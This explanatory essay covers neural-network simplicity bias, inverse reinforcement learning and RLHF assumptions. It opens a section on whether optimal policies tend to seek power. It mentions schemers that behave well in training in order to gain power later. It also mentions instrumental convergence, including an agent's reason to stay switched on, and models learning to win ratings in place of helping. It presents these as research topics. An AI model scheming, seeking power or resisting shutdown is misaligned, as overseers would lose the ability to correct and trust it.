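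The theorem assumes that a small network can closely approximate the true function. Like the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation, it covers only new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training examples.

### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

Developers train networks with SGD, which could in principle favour very different functions from those random sampling favours. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two on real data in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. In their main experiment, they trained a network on 10,000 images from the MNIST dataset to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, which gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions that fit the training data.

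They trained the network a million times from different random starting points and counted how often each function appeared. They could not feasibly sample the network's parameters at random, because random parameters almost never fit 10,000 images, so they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives the same results as random sampling when a network is infinitely wide.

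Training with SGD and sampling from a Gaussian process both put 90% of the probability on the same few tens of functions out of 10³⁰. The two probabilities for each of these functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The networks trained with SGD mislabelled 1.88% of the test images on average, and the samples from the Gaussian process mislabelled 1.61%. Only about one in 10²⁵ of the functions that fit the training data makes three or fewer errors on the test images, so a learner that picked uniformly among them would essentially never find one.

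Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for several variants of SGD, for other architectures, and for data that included film reviews and pictures of clothing. The optimizer (the method that adjusts the parameters) and settings such as the number of examples per step affected the probabilities slightly. They concluded that most of the inductive bias is present before training starts.

If SGD produced a seriously bad function once in a billion runs, the experiment's million runs would probably have missed it. The researchers could calculate very low probabilities for such functions under random sampling, but they could only conjecture that the same holds for SGD.

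Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss landscape is all you need*, tested random sampling without the Gaussian approximation, with a method they call "guess and check". They repeatedly drew every parameter at random between −1 and 1 until the network labelled all the training images correctly. The network had more than 10,000 parameters, and the task was to tell apart two classes of images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. They confirmed that some parameter settings get every training image right and all 10,000 test images wrong. Even so, the networks found by guessing did about as well on the test images as networks trained with SGD.

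The experiment used only 2 to 32 training images, because guessing quickly becomes impractical as images are added. If a guess has an even chance of being right on each image, fitting 32 images takes about 4 billion guesses on average. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free search methods and again got similar results. They acknowledge that these runs don't directly test whether random sampling is enough.

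Their comparison also depends on matching networks by loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Loss can keep falling after a network gets all the training labels right, as its outputs become more clear-cut, and networks with lower loss did better on the test images. Guessing mostly finds networks with relatively high loss, so SGD would have looked much better without the matching. SGD therefore helps partly by reaching low-loss settings that guessing rarely finds.

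In matrix factorization, a simplified model that theorists use in place of real networks, guess and check provably generalizes worse as the network gets wider, and gradient descent outperforms it. Greater depth makes guess and check generalize better. The finding that the optimizer matters little may therefore not hold for every architecture.

On balance, the parameter-function map seems to be the main reason small networks generalize at all, with the optimizer responsible for smaller differences. If so, switching between standard optimizers is unlikely to change the general kind of function that training produces, but changing the architecture or the starting parameters could change it a great deal.

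### How strong the bias has to be

Simple functions and good performance could go together for some reason other than simplicity bias. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this by weakening the bias and measuring the result. They used networks with the tanh activation function, which squeezes each neuron's total into the range from −1 to 1. In these networks, complex functions become more common when the random starting weights are more spread out. They compared a spread of 1 with a spread of 8 on the same problem of seven yes-or-no inputs, training on 64 of the 128 possible cases and testing on the rest.

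The networks with widely spread weights did much worse when the target function was simple. Both types did badly when it was very complex. A third learner, which picked uniformly at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance on any target. By Wolpert's theorem, all three learners perform equally well on average over all possible targets.

The weakened bias was still very large by ordinary standards. In the networks with a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more likely than an average function. This was not enough, because complex functions are so numerous. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK), then together they have a probability proportional to

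2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1 − a)K).

When a = 1, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. When a = 0.8, functions of complexity 100 are together about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 50, even though each individual function of complexity 100 is far less likely than each one of complexity 50. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that the networks with a spread of 1 were close to the point where the effects cancel, while those with a spread of 8 mostly produced complex functions.

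The seven-input experiment bears on counting arguments, which infer that training will probably produce a hypothesis of a certain kind because there are more hypotheses of that kind. One such argument predicts that training will produce schemers, models that behave well in training to gain power later for their own goals. In the experiment, complex functions outnumbered simple ones by the same amount in both types of network, but only one type mostly produced complex functions. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing both how fast the number of hypotheses rises with complexity and how fast the probability of each one falls.

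The researchers found the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where a larger spread of starting weights led to more errors on new images. The compression tests by Goldblum and colleagues suggest that a simplicity bias helps on such data because the target functions are simple too.

### Bad solutions nearby that training does not find

A group led by Tom Goldstein at the University of Maryland went looking for settings that fit the training data and fail elsewhere. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, "poisoned" the training by adding a second set of examples from the same source and rewarding the network for getting them wrong. The quantity to reduce was

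(1 − β) × (loss on the training examples) + β × (loss on the poison examples, with wrong answers as the target),

where β sets how much the poison counts. A network with enough parameters can make both parts very small. It then has nearly perfect accuracy on the training data but generalizes badly.

Huang and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem in which a network has to separate two classes of points arranged in interlocking spirals. Ordinary training gave perfect accuracy on the training points and 98.5% on new ones. The poisoned networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but scored under 53% on new points, where chance is 50%. The researchers then ran the poisoned training from many positions along the path that ordinary training had taken, and found bad solutions close to every one.

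They repeated the comparison with photographs of house numbers. Both networks had the same architecture and starting parameters, and both got 100% of the training images right. The ordinary network scored 97.1% on the test images, and the poisoned one scored 28.2%.

Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary training misses the bad solutions because they occupy much less volume in parameter space than the good ones. The parameters of a good solution can usually change a little without changing how the network classifies the training data. In a bad solution, the boundary between the classes twists around individual training points, so small changes to the parameters put some of those points on the wrong side. The region of low loss around a good solution is therefore wider. Even a small difference in width produces a large difference in volume, because it compounds across every parameter. With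 10,000 parameters, a region 1% wider in every direction has 1.01^10,000, or about 10⁴³, times the volume.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) extends the experiment to MNIST and CIFAR-10. The poisoned solutions typically had much smaller volumes, and adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to make a noticeable difference. These volumes are hard to measure. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found that earlier methods underestimated them by millions of orders of magnitude. Their method reduces the error, but does not eliminate it, by using information from the optimizer to find the directions in which a region extends furthest. They still estimated smaller volumes for regions that generalize badly.

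Their estimate can also serve as a measure of complexity. If random parameters have a chance p of behaving like a given trained network, log₂(1/p) is roughly the number of bits needed to specify that behaviour. A chance of one in 2^1,000, for example, corresponds to 1,000 bits. This measure is relative to a particular architecture and does not require choosing a programming language. It rises as a language model trains.

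The poisoned networks show that many solutions fit the training data but fail on new cases. None of the ordinary runs ended at such a solution, which is evidence that ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. But this evidence covers only networks that fail on ordinary new examples, which a routine test would detect. A network could also do well on every example from the usual source and behave badly only in unfamiliar situations. The poisoning experiments did not measure the volume of such solutions.

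The solution SGD finds also depends on the network's starting parameters. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) describes how to use only the training images, without their labels, to construct starting parameters from which plain SGD converges to a solution that generalizes badly. From a random starting point, plain SGD finds a good solution. The reassuring results about SGD were obtained from random starting points, but developers often start from a network that has already had other training.

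### Simple for a network and simple for a person

A simplicity bias helps only if the intended function is simple for the network, and a function that is simple for people may not be. Parity, for example, outputs "yes" when an odd number of its inputs are "yes". A person can state it in one sentence and program it in one line, but changing any single input changes the output. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews work by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showing that functions this sensitive are hard for transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, to learn. The solutions that compute them occupy sharp, narrow regions of parameter space, which training has trouble finding.

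The opposite mismatch occurs when the simple function a network learns is not the one people intended. Harshay Shah and colleagues showed this in "The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" (2020) with images made of two halves. Each image in one class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and each image in the other had a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. A network could classify every training image correctly by using the digit, the vehicle or both.

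After training the networks, the researchers replaced the digits with random ones and kept the vehicles. Accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance. When they randomized the vehicles and kept the digits, accuracy barely changed. The networks had learned to use only the digit, although the vehicle was just as reliable a guide in the training data. The same networks could learn to recognize vehicles when there were no digits. Ordinary test images, with matching halves, would not have revealed this reliance on the digit.

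Here the data fit two simple rules, and the bias towards simplicity consistently led networks to the same one. Whether that was a good result depends on which rule the developers wanted. If they wanted a vehicle detector, the bias made the wrong result more likely. Results showing that networks avoid patternless functions don't help with this problem, because neither rule is patternless.

Shortcut learning occurs when a network relies on a feature that works in the training data but not where people want to use the network. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could identify which hospital system an image came from, and pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals than in others, so the source of an image helped predict the diagnosis. The networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data.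 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that standard image networks rely heavily on texture. When shown a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, the networks tended to label it "elephant", while people labeled it "cat".

Architecture can change which functions are simple. Damien Teney and colleagues found in 2024 that the simplicity bias of random networks depends on components such as the ReLU activation function, and that other components can produce a bias towards more complex functions. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a 2025 follow-up in which Teney and colleagues designed activation functions to create a complexity bias. The networks in use today have a simplicity bias partly because researchers kept the designs that worked well on the problems they cared about.

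Simplicity depends on the architecture, much as description length depends on the language in the oatmeal example. Once the architecture is fixed, though, we can't also choose the measure of simplicity. We can then train the network on data that leave the answer open and see which function it learns. Shah and colleagues did this for digits and vehicles, and the result did not depend on anyone's opinion about which is simpler.

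### How far the results extend to large language models

Large language models also show a simplicity bias in some tests. Goldblum and colleagues found that they assign higher probabilities to less complex sequences, even when their parameters are random and untrained. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* reviews evidence that transformers have a stronger simplicity bias than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. It also describes a 2023 study in which researchers trained transformers on short inputs and tested them on longer ones. The transformers learned the shortest program that fit the data, as measured in RASP, a small language built around the operations a transformer can perform.

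The simplicity bias of transformers can also hinder learning. *Sometimes less is more* reports that the bias is strong enough for researchers to construct noisy datasets from which transformers fail to learn the right function. It also describes experiments by François Charton and Julia Kempe in which transformers with a fixed training budget learned some algorithmic tasks better from a small set of repeated examples than from a larger set seen once. What a transformer learns can therefore depend on the training schedule as well as the architecture and the task.

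Other biases of transformers have no obvious connection to simplicity. Li (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found that an untrained transformer already strongly favours certain tokens, the words or pieces of words it outputs. Which tokens it favours depends on the random numbers that set its starting parameters. Traces of this preference survive extensive training, and Li uses them to tell apart models that differ only in their random start. This shows that some arbitrary features of a starting point can last, but not that the random start affects anything important, such as a model's goals.

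The measurements on small networks do not carry over directly to language models. Mingard and colleagues could identify a function by the labels it gave 100 images. A language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens after each of an enormous number of possible texts, so no sample could estimate the probability of a whole function. Most of the small networks were also trained until they made no errors on the training data. Language models usually see most of their text only a few times and never predict it perfectly, so training them is only loosely a choice among functions that fit all the data.

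Later training also starts from a model already trained on huge amounts of text. The relevant weight of a function is then its share of the parameters near the existing model, which may be very different from its share of random parameters. Guessing can still work in this setting. In one experiment, researchers made 5,000 random changes to the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter language model, kept the best versions and combined their answers to arithmetic puzzles by vote. The results were competitive with standard training methods. Changes that improved performance were also more common around larger models. The volume of good solutions near a model thus seems to matter in large models too, but that volume results from the earlier training.

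Mingard, Rees and colleagues distinguish why networks with many parameters generalize at all, which their work addresses, from what makes one network better than another. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the simplicity bias present at the start of training.

The general lesson from the small networks is likely to hold for language models. No network that anyone has measured gives equal weight to all functions, so an argument that assumes equal weights gives no reason to expect a particular outcome from training. The specific numbers are much less likely to carry over, and the experiments on small networks did not compare the kinds of hypotheses usually discussed in safety arguments. For example, "help the user" and "get high ratings from the user" are both short descriptions in English, and both would lead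 to the same behaviour in most training examples. A bias against patternless functions does not determine which of the two a model would learn, and their lengths in English are a poor guide to how much of a transformer's parameter space each one occupies.

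## Inferring a person's values from their behaviour

Even if developers could predict exactly which function a network will learn, they would still have to decide which function they want. Nobody has written down everything people value in a form a machine could use, so some researchers have proposed that machines infer what people want from their behaviour. A theorem from 2017 seems to rule this out. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, it still holds when simpler hypotheses get more weight.

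The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores states or actions, and the machine searches for a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that earns as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine is given someone's policy and searches for the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They named "degeneracy" as a key issue, meaning that the same behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

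### Ambiguities that more observation can remove

In the standard setting there is a finite list of states, and each action moves the person from one state to another with known probabilities. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full amount. Ng and Russell proved that a policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

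(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a list the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward the policy collects starting from each state. The condition therefore means the person could not do better by taking action a once and then returning to the policy. A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, and infinitely many other rewards may meet it too.

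Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the causes of this ambiguity. Some of it comes only from how we write down a reward function, since doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change what the person would do. Observation also can't rule out a reward of zero everywhere, because any behaviour is consistent with caring about nothing. Amin and Singh set these cases aside and ask whether experiments can resolve the remaining ambiguity.

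Suppose a person in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y on the way gives a smaller reward. We can't tell which from one maze, but we can by moving the walls and watching where the person goes. If they go to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then y is worth something to them, and we can use the distances to estimate how much compared with x.

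An experimenter who could build any environment would need few experiments to infer a person's rewards. Amin and Singh's procedure finds the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs. For every other state, it then offers a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. Each answer halves the range of odds at which the person could be indifferent. With 100 states, the procedure takes seven rounds to find the best state, seven more to find the worst, and ten rounds of gambles to place all the other rewards to within a thousandth of the full range. It assumes that the person chooses optimally in every environment, which real people don't do.

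### Separating what people want from how they choose

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a machine can infer about a person's values from their behaviour when it does not know how rational the person is. They describe the person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. To make the inference easier, they assume that the machine knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

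Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Three compatible pairs are especially easy to build. The first combines an indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The third combines an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

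Suppose a canteen offers cake and fruit, and a woman takes the cake every day. Each of the three pairs gives a different explanation of her behaviour.

| Reading | Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What a machine maximizing this reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | takes the food with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | cake |
| Perverse | takes the food with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | fruit |
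| Indifferent | takes the cake whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | either |

All three readings predict that the woman will eat cake every day. Watching more of her lunches, or her dinners, will not separate them, because each reading can be extended to fit any other behaviour. In the oatmeal example, the compatible hypotheses made different predictions about unseen bowls, so another labelled bowl would have eliminated some of them. Here the compatible pairs make the same predictions about everything the woman will ever do and differ only on what would be good for her.

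The perverse reading is implausible, but a milder version of it is often true. She may prefer to eat fruit for her health but give in to temptation. A machine designed to help her has to choose between that reading and the rational one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also state what this ignorance could cost, using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. The regret of a policy is the gap between the reward it collects and the most that any policy could collect. Whatever policy π the machine follows,

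max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R).

Under some reward function, the machine falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest shortfall possible under any reward function. Some reward function R has the widest gap between its best and worst policies. Under R, the machine falls short of the best policy by some part of that gap. Under −R, the best and worst policies swap places, so the machine falls short by the rest. The two shortfalls add up to the whole gap, so at least one must be half of it or more. This proves that such a reward function exists, but gives no reason to think it is probable.

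### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

In the oatmeal example, a prior that favours short descriptions was enough to choose between learners. Armstrong and Mindermann, who measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, argue that such a prior is not enough to choose between pairs.

Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns any program that describes a compatible pair into a program for π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. The three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate can each be built from π with similarly short instructions, so none is much more complex than π. The complexity of all three is therefore within a small constant of that of the simplest compatible pair. If the true pair contains much more information than the policy, the simplicity prior will favour the degenerate pairs over it.

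A second result holds however complex the true pair is. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) fits the behaviour whenever (p, R) does, and its description differs only by two minus signs. The behaviour of someone who pursues what they want, with the usual human failings, therefore also fits someone who hates those things but plans so badly that they pursue them anyway.

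This argument rests on symmetry and needs no uniform prior. In the canteen, suppose we care only about which food has the higher reward. There are four possible planners: greedy, anti-greedy, "always cake" and "always fruit". Write g, a and c for the prior weights of the first three, and suppose each food is equally likely beforehand to have the higher reward. After the woman takes the cake,

P(cake has the higher reward) = (g + c) / (g + a + 2c).

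If g = a, this equals one half for every value of c. An observer whose prior gives very unequal weights to different planners can still learn nothing about what she wants, as long as the prior gives each planner and its negative equal weight.

Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the indifferent pair, because it runs about as fast as π itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use different degenerate pairs in different situations.

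### Two weaker steps in the argument

Description length depends on the language, as the "yo" and "ney" example showed. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result is false in some languages. For example, a language could encode the true pair as a single 0 and give every other pair an extremely long description. They therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negating a reward or finding the best-scoring action add at most c bits, where c seems intuitively low.

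Ordinary programming languages probably meet this condition, but the size of c matters. If the weight of a pair halves with each extra bit, ten bits change the odds by a factor of about 1,000, so two pairs of "comparable complexity" can have very different probabilities. That would help only if the perverse pair had the longer description, which nothing guarantees. For example, a description that lists pain as bad can list it as good without getting longer.

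The claim that the true pair is complex is less secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They count a pair as reasonable if it fits human judgements about rationality, and they argue that spelling out those judgements takes a great deal of information. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner would have to give the size of this effect for chocolate, for wine and for each individual. They add that the judgements vary in ways the policy does not determine. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour differently, and the order of questions can change what people say about their own values.

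The details of such biases support the conjecture less than they seem to, because the policy already includes how a person behaves after seeing any given digits. Most of the support has to come from the variation in people's judgements. But even if the conjecture is false and the true pair is among the simplest, its mirror image is almost as simple.

### The assumptions people make about each other

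People infer what others want every day, and their inferences often agree. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can do this even when the actions they see end in failure. Someone who watches a traveller run for a train and miss it still infers that the traveller wanted to catch it. The paper's program makes similar inferences by modelling a person as someone who plans a short way ahead, acts and then plans again.

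People's ability to infer each other's values does not contradict the theorem, which applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People cannot learn these assumptions just by observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the result as an instance of Hume's claim that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be.

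In the canteen formula, a modest assumption about the planner can make a single choice strong evidence of the person's values. If the greedy planner has a weight of 0.9, the anti-greedy one 0.02, and "always cake" and "always fruit" 0.04 each, seeing the person choose cake at one lunch raises the probability that cake has the higher reward from 50% to 94%.

Evidence other than behaviour can also help. In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a strong hand that, given the odds, should win. Bob has been betting as if his hand were stronger, and Alice calls his bet. Her call fits two explanations. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. Anyone who could see whether her reasoning used the cards or Bob's manner would know which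 explanation was right, but they would first have to work out which processes in her brain represent each one.

### Learning people's biases from data

Another proposal is to have the machine learn the planner too. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the harm a wrong planner can do. A graduate student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but works through the final nights and still misses the deadline. A machine that attributes this to a preference for short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

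Shah and colleagues tested the proposal with simulated people who moved around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward. One type of simulated person planned optimally and five had a bias, such as overconfidence, short-sightedness or a tendency to be tempted by nearby rewards. Each of the six types also had a noisy version. A neural network learned to imitate how the simulated people planned, while the training procedure adjusted the estimated rewards. The researchers then measured what share of the maximum reward a machine would collect if it planned with the inferred rewards.

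| Assumption about the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
| The person is rational apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Learned, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned first on tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned together with the rewards, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. The network with no starting assumption learned almost nothing useful about the rewards, but it was better at predicting behaviour. On new grids it predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the network that started near-optimal.

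The successes came from simple simulations in which each person had the same bias on every task. Imitating a planner with a neural network also reduced accuracy. With an exact planner, the machine collected 98.1% of the reward when the person really was optimal, about 11 points more than with a learned one. With the same exact planner, it collected only 8.7% when the person was noisy, so a precise but wrong model did much worse than a rough one fitted to the data.

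A bias can even make a person's values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone who could reach either of two rewards only by passing close to a hole. A rational person stays away whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer can't tell which one they value more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but the observer can learn from this only by knowing that the person is an optimist.

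The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had earlier described the same difficulty as the "easy goal inference problem". In this problem, a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version far from solved. A perfect model of behaviour lets a machine imitate people, but to outperform them it must know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. He therefore calls the model of error "the main affair", and he expects ordinary progress in AI to improve prediction without providing such a model.

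Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow areas such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. The grid experiments fit his view, since prediction alone failed and a crude assumption about rationality helped considerably in a simple setting.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

If a machine needs an assumption about the planner, it matters how accurate that assumption has to be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the three planner models that most algorithms use. The first assumes that the person is optimal, the second that the person chooses better actions with higher probability, and the third that the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for unpredictability.

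Some ambiguity remains even when the model is exactly right. One can assign any number Φ(s) to each state s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ without changing how policies compare. This is called potential shaping. The added terms cancel along any path, except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state s₀. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that behaviour under a model of the third kind identifies the reward only up to potential shaping.

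Skalse and Abate show that such ambiguities do no harm while the machine uses the inferred reward in the environment where it learned it. The ambiguities can matter in a new environment. Suppose someone avoids a riverside path on which one walk in ten ends with wet shoes. They may dislike the path itself, with a penalty of 1 per walk, or dislike wet shoes, with a penalty of 10 each time. The average penalty is 1 per walk in both cases, so the behaviour is the same. After a flood, when half of all walks end with wet shoes, the average penalty is still 1 on the first explanation but 5 on the second.

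Small errors in the model can be just as damaging. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale where 0.5 means almost unrelated and 1 means opposite. They prove that under all three models, any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however tiny, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one. This can happen through potential shaping. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.99 treats a reward function and its shaped versions as interchangeable. If the person's discount factor is 0.98, the terms added by shaping no longer cancel, and each state s′ visited contributes an extra 0.01 × Φ(s′) before discounting. If Φ is a million in some state, that extra reward is 10,000.

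These are worst cases, and this one depends on a reward function with huge components that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed policy can be disastrous, but they note that the proof uses reward functions very close to zero everywhere, which are probably rare. They leave most work on likely rewards, as opposed to possible ones, to future research. They also report that in the experiments in *Human irrationality*, wrong models of behaviour caused large errors, which shrank as the models improved.

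A machine cannot detect a wrong model by checking whether some reward fits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that under the third model, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is the right policy for some reward. The algorithm will therefore always find a reward, even for people who do not choose the way it assumes. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues also showed in 2025 that a learned reward function can have low training error and still lead to a policy with high regret.

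### Learning from comparisons

Developers of chatbots mostly ask people for judgements instead of watching their daily lives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the chatbot to earn a high score from it. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer with reward r₁ beats one with reward r₂ with probability

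1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this rule is a planner. It describes annotators who want the better answer but make random mistakes, and make fewer of them when the gap in reward is wide. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, the comparisons determine only differences in reward. This is harmless when choosing between answers to the same prompt.

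Systematic mistakes cause more trouble than random ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The resulting labels could mean either that annotators value confidence or that they value truth and mistake confidence for a sign of it. The Bradley–Terry model assumes the first, so training on its scores pushes the chatbot towards sounding confident. More labels of the same kind would only increase the reward model's certainty that annotators value confidence. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies part of the problem by noting that a label records which answer won but not which qualities decided it.

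Annotators also differ from one another, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal the mix of preferences in a group. Suppose half of one group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both groups, yet everyone's second choice is B in the first group and A in the second. If each comparison comes from a different person, the two groups produce the same data. Asking people to rank all three answers would remove this ambiguity, as new walls did in the maze.

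By default, the training method determines how different people's preferences are combined. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the combined score is not a neutral "human preference" and can act like a hidden rule for weighing some people's interests against others'.

### Whether language models supply the missing assumptions

Large language models learn from text full of judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, such as "she meant to catch the early train but overslept". To predict such text well, a model has to capture many of the normative assumptions people share. A developer might then be able to ask for "what she wants" without writing those assumptions down.

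The conjecture that the true pair is complex would be weaker if complexity were measured for a system that already has the concept of a person's wants and biases. Writing them out in an ordinary programming language might take a very long program, but a few words may be enough for such a system to pick them out. The mirror image, with the wants reversed, would still take only a few more words to describe, but people have no difficulty asking for what someone wants instead of its opposite.

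The proposal still relies on normative assumptions, because writing is behaviour too. Someone has to decide to treat what people write about their wants as evidence of those wants, not merely as more behaviour to predict. That assumption is far easier to state than a full theory of human error, and it seems roughly right for everyday cases. It helps less where the texts conflict, or where few people have reliable judgement, as in Christiano's example of designing a city. The proposal also leaves open whether a model would report what it has learned.

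### From "not from behaviour alone" to "not at all"

The theorems about planners show that behaviour does not determine what people value without assumptions about how people choose, and that a general preference for simplicity does not replace those assumptions. To conclude that machines cannot learn values, one must also assume that no suitable assumption is available. Armstrong and Mindermann reject that premise. They call their result "no reason for despair" and propose searching for the smallest sufficient set of normative assumptions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) cites a 2024 argument that goes further, claiming that reliably aligning language models with human values is provably impossible. The theorems about planners do not support so strong a claim.

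Every learner relies on assumptions, called its inductive bias, but wrong assumptions about values can be harder to detect. A learner with the wrong bias about oatmeal will eventually mislabel a bowl, whereas a machine may always predict a person's behaviour perfectly and still work against what the person wants because its normative assumption is wrong.

One response is the assistance game, in which the machine is uncertain about a person's reward function and treats the person's choices and corrections as evidence about it. This gives the machine a reason to accept correction. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that such a machine still assumes the person has a reward function. A person may want cake at noon and wish by evening that they had eaten fruit, without having any fixed ranking of the two. Better inference would not find a reward function in that case, and someone would have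 to decide which wish the machine should serve.

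## The theorem that most reward functions favour keeping power

Some writers argue that we can partly predict what a machine will do without knowing its goals, because very different goals call for the same means. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee and one whose goal is to prove theorems both have a reason to stay switched on. Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argued that certain things would help an agent succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These include survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

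Later writers often group these together as power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that advanced AI could threaten humanity, and one of its main premises is that "many goals incentivize power-seeking". Words like "many" and "a wide range" raise the question of how many goals power helps with. If it helps with most possible goals, perhaps an AI with an unknown goal will probably seek power.

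### Counting rewards in a small environment

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turn the idea into a theorem. They fix an environment, which is a finite list of states and the actions that lead from one to another. They then vary the reward function and ask which actions the optimal policies take.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. "Stop" puts the agent in an off state for ever. "Continue" leads to a junction with doors to three rooms, A, B and C, and the agent stays for ever in whichever room it enters. Suppose also that only the long-run average reward matters, so the states the agent passes through make no difference.

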